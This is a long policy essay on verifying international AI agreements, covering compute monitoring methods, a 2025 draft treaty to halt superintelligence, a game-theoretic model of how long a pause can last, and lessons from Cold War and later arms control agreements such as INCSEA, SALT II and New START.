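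Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of attempting one. G is how much better off the cheating state would be if it had just acquired the weapons than if it were punished. S is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts future payoffs.

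The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and δ is rounded up to 1. If a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the rival needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 15 per cent, the rival needs at least 76 per cent. Inspections can raise the chance of detection, but if the inspected state can safely allow only enough access to raise it to 60 per cent, an agreement is possible only for the slower technology, the one with a 10 per cent chance of success.

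Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would know at once if its rival broke the deal, and would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

Because of this trade-off, hawks can say that the rival will cheat undetected if the checks are light, or that foreign inspectors will spy if they are intrusive. A negotiator who strengthens the checks to satisfy hawks at home will alarm hawks in the other country, as well as people at home whose own sites must be open to inspectors. Domestic opposition can also have other causes. Satellites could already count most of the missiles that SALT II limited, yet Sam Nunn still wanted a larger defence budget before he would support it. Coe and Vaynman therefore overstate their case when they argue that domestic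 politics makes arms control difficult only because of the trade-off.

In the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers could limit large warships without inspections because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its military stockpiles were, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

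Iraq shows how easily a rival can misread a refusal. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the office that had hidden the programmes. That office also ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war. If China refused to let inspectors into a data centre, Washington would likewise be unsure why.

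The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. American negotiators first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At the one missile factory that inspectors could monitor, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also overruled their military's opposition to inspections after concluding that the military mainly wanted to hide its own waste and incompetence.

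### Why AI is harder to inspect than missiles

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies and finds that the severity of the trade-off depends on two properties of the technology. One is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might find.

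| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on spying or limited inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear material: close inspection needed but tolerable | Anti-satellite weapons since the 1970s: no agreement |

The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. American officials insisted it was civilian but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. The Reagan administration also thought inspections could expose military and commercial secrets.

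Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have the same problem, and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". An inspector might need to examine a system's inner workings to know whether it was military, and the same methods could be in use across much of a country's army and economy. But AI is not among their 24 cases, so they are extrapolating from other technologies, and their prediction concerns military uses of AI. To check an agreement limiting the compute a developer may use for training, inspectors would count chips and measure how long the chips ran, without needing to know what the model was for. This makes cheating easier to detect, but inspections could still expose secrets, since the same data centres serve banks, hospitals and armies.

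Companies are another group of opponents. During negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. AI developers would have more at stake, because a trained model is a file that a thief can copy.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit their behaviour with AI rather than their capabilities. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences likewise expects future arms control to be split between limits on weapons that states can monitor and agreements to avoid certain behaviour. Behaviour is easier to observe than capabilities, but a state can respond only after the damage is done.

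### Six ways to check an AI agreement

Most proposals for checking limits on AI start with chips. Tracking would record where each chip goes, from the factory to the data centre. Few companies can make advanced AI chips or the equipment for them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could track new chips from these few factories, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

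Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only 15 per cent of all the chips, although Epoch did not look for small sites. A rival could also use a complete register to learn how much compute a country had and where to attack it.

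Satellites can find large data centres without the owner's permission, so they reveal little that a rival could not already learn. The main sign is cooling equipment, though heat can also be visible in infrared images. This method is ready to use, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that it is reliable only for data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to run some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cheat could avoid detection by spreading the chips over smaller buildings. Electricity records could help to find those buildings but might also expose factories and military sites. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often relying on it would raise false alarms.

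On-site inspection is the most direct check. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this could begin immediately, and that greater access can often replace technology that isn't ready. But inspection also exposes the most, because inspectors would learn a site's layout and security and might get close enough to steal a model. They could also miss violations at undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider inspection technically sufficient for declared sites, because inspectors who remained unsure could have the power cut off. They leave aside whether any government would permit this.

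Counting chips does not show what they are used for. Developers could keep records of every training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of some runs to see whether the results matched, then add up the chip-hours the records covered. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit in a draft treaty discussed below, would take about 700,000 chip-hours. Even if inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the centre's chip-hours, the remaining 360,000 a month would be enough for one forbidden run every two months.

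Repeating a run also requires the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose repeating the run in a data centre that both sides trust, but call such a facility "a tall order". A cryptographic proof could in theory confirm the records without revealing their contents, but Ansari counts such proofs among the least mature methods. Today's rules on compute in the United States, Britain and the European Union all rely on figures that companies report themselves.

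Devices on or beside the chips might ease the trade-off most, since engineers could design them to report compliance and little else, like the missile sensor. One proposed design adds 10,000 small security blocks to a chip to count its operations and stop it when its allowance runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the chip to monitor everything that enters and leaves. A chip's response times to servers around the world could also show roughly where it is.

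None of these devices is ready for use against a determined state. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key, for example, could falsify the location it reports. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip meters and another 4 years to install them widely. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one sealed device in under two years and then add it to existing chips. A simpler option is to limit how much data can flow between groups of chips, so that they can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Beijing might object to any such American-designed device, fearing that it could also be used to spy on Chinese chips or switch them off.

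Software can also classify what chips are doing from their use of power, memory and network connections. One such classifier identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the users in those tests were cooperative. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested classifiers against people trying to fool them.

Interviews and whistleblower protections may be the best way to find what the other methods miss, because they can reveal a secret project wherever its chips are. Scher and Thiergart consider them likely to be effective and note their strong precedent. The United States learned about much of Iraq's hidden weapons work only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in a family dispute, but an agreement cannot depend on such luck. Small projects have fewer people who might talk, and a government can threaten those who do. Interviews can also reveal almost anything else an employee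 knows, so hawks would want to limit the questions.

If rivals agreed on shared tests of dangerous abilities, a developer could submit a safer model than the one it used. Secure hardware could let both sides run an agreed test on the right model without seeing its contents. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions soon but doubt that current chips would withstand a state's attempts to break in. An embedded evaluator, an outside expert with nearly the same access as an employee, could also check which model a company was using.

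### What the 2025 draft treaty would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has published a draft treaty that combines nearly all of these methods. No government has adopted it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council and could admit others.

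| Activity | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | No restriction |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only in monitored sites |
| Research that advances superintelligence or weakens verification | Banned |

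The draft treaty's limits are strict enough that the developer of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 operations, could not legally have trained it. Both governments would have to help find existing chips and track new ones. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce the ban on research. The draft also protects each country's right to collect intelligence on the other. It allows sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project.

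The limit of 16 chips shows how hard the treaty would be to verify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would draw about 16 kilowatts, less than a six-hundredth of the smallest power draw that satellites can reliably detect. At the speed assumed earlier, they would need about five years to reach the amount of compute at which the treaty bans training. But 100 such groups, each legal on its own, could reach it in about 18 days if they worked together without losing speed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible as dangerous models require less compute.

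Scher and colleagues think the treaty would work technically if it took effect today, but they accept that better algorithms could weaken it, that it could leak sensitive information, and that it would give up the American lead in AI. An American hawk could object to the treaty on all three grounds. The ban on research would be especially difficult to check, because a researcher can develop a better algorithm on a whiteboard. Inspectors who wanted to be sure would have to know what scientists were discussing.

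### How growth in compute shortens the time to respond

Even good checks help only if a government learns of cheating in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that this becomes harder the longer a pause lasts. Gan models a leading country and a follower that both stop improving their AI but keep building data centres. The follower may secretly resume research.

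The follower starts six months behind. It normally gets about 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But compute doubles every six months, so after a two-year pause the follower could catch up in under six months, even though it is no closer in capability.

Each country compares three payoffs. C is the value of a pause that both keep, T is the value of advancing secretly without being stopped in time, and R is the value of an open race. Inspectors find a secret advance at a rate of m per month, so the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if the risk of being caught, and so ending up with R, outweighs the hope of T. Monitoring costs each country η for each unit of m, and neither will pay more than it gains from the pause.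 Both conditions hold if

ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

With Gan's illustrative values (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1 and η = 27), either country will accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. Deterring cheating takes at least 0.383/w findings a month, a minimum that rises as the time to respond, w, gets shorter.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed | Will both countries pay? |
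|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The two limits meet when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the pause can last only 10.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes a pause impossible from the start. If both countries agree to do the same safety research during the pause, and can verify that they do, the pause becomes more valuable and can last 25.5 months. The longest of these pauses is about half as long as the five-year pause in Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan examines with the model.

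Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader that does not depend on learning from it would catch up in 4.4 months. A pause between them is impossible at the basic cost of monitoring, but one could start if that cost fell by half. This matters for the United States and China because the gap between their best models has narrowed.

The exact dates depend on values Gan chose rather than measured, and on the assumption that being overtaken even briefly is a disaster. In the same scenario, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would restart and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. The general result is more reliable, because it follows from compute growing while capability stands still. It also suggests that a pause would last longer if it limited chip production, as the draft treaty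 does.

Gan's standard for good monitoring is also much lower than a sceptical legislator's. At the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, because that is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. About two in three attempts would still succeed. By the same formula, a legislator who wanted an even chance would need 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than either country will accept. A 90 per cent chance would require 0.19, about three and a half times the most they will accept. A hawk who believes that China would cheat whatever the odds has good reason to want a higher chance of detection.

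Monitoring deters cheating only if a government will act on what it finds. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically unwilling to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. In Gan's main example, a country that discovers cheating values resuming the race at 1 and waiting at 0.6, so its threat to resume is believable. But when Gan uses the much greater danger of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would at first rather wait than race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the pause then holds only until month 10.4. Greater fear of an AI race may therefore make it harder for a leader to threaten one believably.

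Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but not the secrets it reveals, while Coe and Vaynman count the secrets but treat the money as negligible. Monitoring a real agreement on AI would take money and effort and also reveal secrets, so the agreement would probably end sooner than Gan's dates suggest.

### Lessons from nuclear verification

Baker's 2023 study of what nuclear verification can teach AI treaties, as Gan summarises it, stresses that inspectors must detect cheating quickly and that states must update the rules as technology changes. Both are harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium is slow and usually takes large plants, which gives inspectors time. The compute needed for a dangerous model falls as algorithms improve, so a fixed limit on training compute permits more capable models every year.

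If every change to the limit needed the Senate's consent, 34 senators could block an update even after the limit had become useless. The draft treaty would avoid this by leaving the decisions to a small council, but American hawks might then object that China had a say over what American companies could build.

An American assessment of a later nuclear treaty, START, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and having time to respond to it. The second task was easier for nuclear inspectors because a few hidden warheads changed little when a treaty allowed hundreds. A small breach of a limit on AI training might also be harmless, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, which is why Scher and colleagues set their limits so low.

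States also accepted nuclear inspectors because a nuclear plant has few connections to the rest of a country's economy or armed forces. In 1967, West German officials feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets for the Soviet Union. But according to Vaynman and Volpe, they raised no concerns about security beyond the civilian nuclear programme and saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. A large AI data centre may serve thousands of customers, so its owner would have to satisfy more people.

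Nuclear practice offers a useful standard for AI hardware. Ansari argues that devices need not be impossible to tamper with, as long as inspectors can tell when someone has tampered with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency works on this principle when it inspects nuclear sites. Adopting this standard would make the engineering easier, but a broken seal proves only that something happened, and a government would still have to decide how to respond.

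### Which agreements a sceptical legislature could accept

An incident channel and an exchange of published methods for testing models need almost no verification, because neither requires a country to give something up in the expectation that its rival will too. Vaynman describes a range from intrusive verification to minimal transparency, and both measures belong at the minimal transparency end.

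Promises about behaviour vary more in how easily they can be checked. A country would usually notice if AI agents attacked its power grid, although it might struggle to prove who had sent them. A promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons would be almost impossible to check without access to the most secret military systems, so each side would have to accept the other's word. Responding after a promise is broken would also be no use if the result was a superintelligence that nobody could control.

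The United States and China could go somewhat further and declare their largest data centres. Satellites can find sites above about 10 megawatts, so each government could compare the other's list with its own intelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise relied on their own satellites to check compliance with SALT I. This would require no inspectors, so hawks could not object that inspectors would steal secrets. The declarations would give both governments a starting count, but would not show what the chips were doing.

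A cap on training could not satisfy a sceptical Senate today. The locations of millions of chips are not publicly known, the devices that would protect secrets are years from wide use, and the inspections that could begin now would expose the models that each side most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even at short notice, but they assume that leaders strongly want an agreement, which may not be true of the senators who decide whether to approve a treaty. A ban on research would be even harder to defend.

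A hawkish president might win approval for a cap with weaker checks, as George W. Bush did with the Moscow Treaty. But that treaty could rely on an existing inspection system, and no such system exists for AI.

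## Why some agreements outlast the governments that made them

An agreement can survive strong opposition at home and still end when the next president takes office. Some agreements that never needed a Senate vote have lasted for decades. The table compares nine agreements by legal form, opponents, what those opponents did afterwards and the result.

| Agreement | Legal form | Main opponents | What opponents did afterwards | Result |
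|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incidents at Sea (1972)** | Executive agreement | Pentagon officials angry over Afghanistan | Considered postponing the 1980 review | Reviews as late as 2021 |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972)** | Ratified treaty | Supporters of missile defence | Passed a law in 1999 favouring deployment | US left in 2002 |
| **SALT II (1979)** | Signed treaty without ratification | Reagan and other hawks | Observed the limits, then gave them up | US broke the limits in 1986 |
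| **INF Treaty (1987)** | Ratified treaty | Officials worried about Russian cheating and Chinese missiles | Funded work on a rival missile | US left in 2019 |
| **Nuclear cuts of 1991** | Parallel announcements | Few had time to object | Ordered a new naval missile in 2023 | Largely still in effect |
| **Agreed Framework (1994)** | Political agreement | Republicans in Congress | Restricted money for fuel oil | Collapsed in 2002–03 |
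| **US-China maritime talks (1998)** | Agreement between defence ministries | Unclear | China suspended the talks in 2022 | Talks resumed in 2024 |
| **Iran nuclear deal (2015)** | Political commitments | Republicans and some Democrats | Made the president certify it repeatedly | US left in 2018 |
| **New START (2010)** | Ratified treaty | Officials who wanted China included | Declined to renew the limits | Expired in February 2026 |

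These cases are well known and were chosen because they are interesting, so they don't show how often agreements survive. They also cover American opponents in more detail than foreign ones, because the Americans left behind recorded votes, memoirs and leaked letters.

### How two navies kept an agreement going

The Incidents at Sea Agreement is the closest precedent for an AI incident channel, because it was meant to stop accidents between rivals from escalating. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in March 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in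 Moscow on 25 May 1972. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* records that it took effect the same day. It did not go to the Senate.

The agreement requires captains to stay out of the other navy's formations and to use recognised signals when manoeuvring nearby. They may not stage mock attacks or shine lights at the bridges of the other side's ships, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each navy normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement does not limit how many ships or weapons either side may have. The negotiators also avoided some of the hardest questions. They set no fixed minimum distance between ships and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines.

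When one navy thinks the other has broken a rule, it complains to the naval attaché at the other country's embassy. Delegations from the two navies also meet once a year to review recent incidents. Their first meeting led to a 1973 protocol that extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

The Incidents at Sea agreement came under strain in 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), the United States complained of eight incidents in April alone, most of them around the Harlan County, a landing ship it had sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Pentagon civilians had already considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May or moving it to Vienna, and Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, also considered a postponement. A legal adviser,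 M. J. Cifrino, warned that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation. He added that the review existed so that the navy could complain about violations. His argument prevailed, and the delegation went to Moscow.

The Americans cut back the social programme at the reviews to show their displeasure. This annoyed Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Reagan administration continued the reviews and kept the social programme sparse. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia. The talks themselves stayed cordial.

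In 1983 Reagan's navy secretary, John Lehman, said the agreement had "worked very well". When the Soviets repeated a type of harassment often enough to form a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review and it stopped. When the Soviets complained about how American pilots approached their bombers, the Americans changed their procedures. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He was judging his own navy's work, and the decline may have had other causes, but a hawkish administration had little reason to praise an agreement from the Nixon years.

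The agreement did not settle disputes over where ships could go. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed, and the two governments had to negotiate separate rules on passage the following year.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Navy stopped its regular contacts with the Russian navy but kept holding reviews of the Incidents at Sea agreement (INCSEA). Stars and Stripes reported that the two navies met in Naples in 2015, soon after the United States accused a Russian jet of flying within 10 feet of a reconnaissance plane. They met in Moscow in June 2016, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, although Stars and Stripes (2016) described two more close encounters in the Mediterranean over the previous month. The pandemic prevented a review in 2020, but the navies met in Moscow in May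 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine nine months later, and it is unclear whether the navies have met since. A missed year would not prove that the agreement was over, since the U.S. Naval Institute notes earlier breaks of several years.

### Why American calls to China went unanswered

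The United States and China copied part of this design in their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the agreement used many provisions from the 1972 text, including annual consultations hosted by each country in turn. American officials kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it sounded like the Cold War. In 1998 the two governments also agreed to set up a telephone line between their presidents, and in 2008 they agreed to another between their defence ministries.

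On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. For hours afterwards, American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. China held the crew for 11 days. The two militaries did not discuss the collision under the maritime agreement until September, at a special meeting in Guam.

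On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

Chinese leaders often withhold military contact when they are displeased. They suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed them in 2024. American arms transfers to Taiwan also led them to decline to continue nuclear talks begun in November 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

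A common explanation is that the benefits are uneven. American ships and planes patrol near China far more than Chinese ones do near the United States, so a Chinese hawk can argue that safety rules mainly make American surveillance less risky. This explanation fits the 2001 collision but not the balloon, which was Chinese and over American territory. Another explanation is that Chinese officers are afraid to speak before party leaders have decided what to say. That would explain both silences, but outsiders cannot easily confirm it.

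The maritime talks have therefore lasted a long time without helping much when the two governments needed them. The comparison with the Soviet case is not quite fair, however, because much of the Incidents at Sea Agreement's success came from reviewing incidents weeks or months later, and it never depended on a minister answering the telephone within the hour. An AI incident channel might need to handle both urgent calls and later reviews, since a warning that an AI agent was attacking power grids would be of little use at the next annual review.

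Reviews would also be harder for AI than for ships. When two ships collide, both navies know at once, and each can see later whether the other has stopped the dangerous practice. A Chinese or American company could lose control of a model without anyone abroad noticing. The other government would then not know to raise the incident at the review, and it would have no simple way to check whether the company had fixed the problem.

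### Limits that lasted without ratification

Ronald Reagan campaigned against SALT II, calling it fatally flawed, yet his administration observed its limits for more than five years. In May 1982 he promised not to undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had the navy dismantle an older missile submarine to make room for a new one under the limits. The Senate had never approved the treaty, which would have expired at the end of that year in any case.

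Reagan had a military reason to wait before abandoning SALT II's limits. The treaty allowed each of the largest Soviet missiles no more than ten warheads, and Soviet engineers could have fitted more. Without the limits, the Soviet Union might have added warheads faster than the United States could.

Opponents of the SALT II treaty kept working against it from inside the government. Before Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in November 1985, his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, sent him a letter urging him not to promise to keep observing the treaty, and the letter leaked. The administration accused the Soviet Union of several violations, and in May 1986 Reagan announced that he would no longer base his decisions on the treaty. That November, the US air force exceeded one of the treaty's limits by putting another bomber with cruise missiles into service. The Soviet Union said it would keep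 to the limits for the time being.

The nuclear cuts of 1991 had even less legal backing. On 27 September, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and destroy them. He also removed short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October. Neither leader asked a legislature for approval, and neither side inspected the other. The Soviet Union dissolved in December, and Boris Yeltsin's Russia took over the pledges.

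Speed left opponents little time to organise, and the American military had little reason to fight to keep its battlefield nuclear weapons. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, already thought they were more trouble than they were worth. Both governments also feared what might happen to Soviet warheads if the country broke up.

Without inspections, nobody outside Russia knows how fully it complied. American officials have accused it of keeping some weapons it promised to eliminate. In 2023 Congress ordered the development of a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, against President Biden's wishes. Deploying it would reverse part of the American withdrawal. Even so, the main cuts have lasted more than three decades, despite the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of the two states that made them.

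### Two bargains that needed constant renewal

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 required North Korea to freeze the reactor and other facilities that it could use to make plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States promised to organise the building of two power reactors less suitable for weapons, and to supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until they were ready. President Clinton did not submit the agreement to the Senate. Republicans won both houses of Congress 18 days after the signing. They could not cancel the deal, but they could restrict its funding. Oil often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, although the original target for finishing one was 2003.

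North Korea, meanwhile, was secretly working to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. American officials confronted it in October 2002. The United States and its partners then stopped shipping it oil, North Korea expelled inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006.

North Korea's secret programme gave opponents good reason to say the country could not be trusted. But inspectors had watched the plutonium freeze hold for eight years, and the Bush administration chose not to try to save it. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later wrote that the uranium intelligence had given him the means he wanted to destroy the framework. An opponent who loses one argument may return years later with more authority. Bolton was Trump's national security adviser when the United States left the Iran deal and the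 INF Treaty.

Under the Iran deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment and close inspection, and the United States and five other powers agreed to ease sanctions. Four months earlier, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Congress also passed a law that required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. In September, 58 senators voted to advance a measure against the deal, two short of the 60 needed.

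Because of the certification rule, the deal's opponents did not have to win a new vote. Every three months, Donald Trump had to sign off on an agreement he hated. He did so twice, refused in October 2017 and withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Perkovich points out in *No Losers* that Iran was complying at the time. European governments wanted to keep the deal but could not protect their companies from American sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019.

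### Why two ratified treaties ended

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty almost unanimously. The treaty had no end date, and a permanent commission of American and Soviet officials met to settle disputes about compliance. The Soviet Union violated the treaty by building a radar where it wasn't allowed, then corrected the violation.

By the 1990s many Republicans wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty stood in the way. In 1999 Congress made it national policy to deploy such defences as soon as the technology allowed, and Clinton signed the law. George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, although Russia was complying. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued to stop him and lost. Russia's first response was mild, and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty with Bush five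 months later. But in 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

The INF Treaty ended after Russia violated it. Putin had complained in 2007 that other countries were free to build the missiles Russia had given up, and in 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of testing one. Congress funded research on an American missile of the same range in 2017. Trump's officials also argued that the treaty constrained the United States in Asia, where China had many such missiles and no obligation to limit them. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

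Perkovich writes that Russia has generally tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. He suggests that cheating may be less risky for governments that face no competing parties, independent groups or free press. He also thinks a violation may be a sign that the military balance has shifted since the negotiations and the agreement now favours one side. Such a shift doesn't excuse secret cheating, but it gives negotiators a reason to update the terms before one party decides to escape them.

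### New START after February 2026

New START was due to expire in February 2021 unless it was extended, so its opponents could end it by doing nothing. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years. The first Trump administration did not want to extend it without bringing in China. Joe Biden took office 16 days before the deadline and agreed with Putin on the full five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. If the deadline had fallen a month earlier, the treaty would probably have lapsed.

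The New START treaty kept its limits even after inspections and data exchanges stopped. The United States and Russia suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, Russia formally stopped exchanging data and allowing inspections, but said it would respect the central limits. According to an American report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

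In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two sides had reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, which the Kremlin confirmed but American officials did not. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

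American officials had specific objections to New START. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, complained that it left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, he also called a treaty with only one other nuclear power inappropriate in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026) reported a growing consensus in Congress and the administration that a new agreement must cover China as well as Russia's newer weapons. China replied that the United States and Russia should make cuts first. Democrats introduced resolutions urging a successor treaty and no increase in American forces. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if both abandoned the limits. Much the same argument had kept Reagan within SALT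 II.

Six months later the two countries were not discussing limits, according to a Russian foreign ministry source in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, told the newspaper that he had no information that the United States had exceeded the old limits, though it was preparing the capacity to do so. The situation resembles the later years of SALT II, except that each side now has less evidence that the other is holding back. Satellites could count most of what SALT II limited, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries.

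Agreements about communication have fared better than agreements limiting weapons. On the day New START expired, the United States said it would resume the high-level military dialogue with Russia that had stopped in 2021, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and Russia agree to reestablish military-to-military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026). A 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war remains in force, as Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* noted in October.

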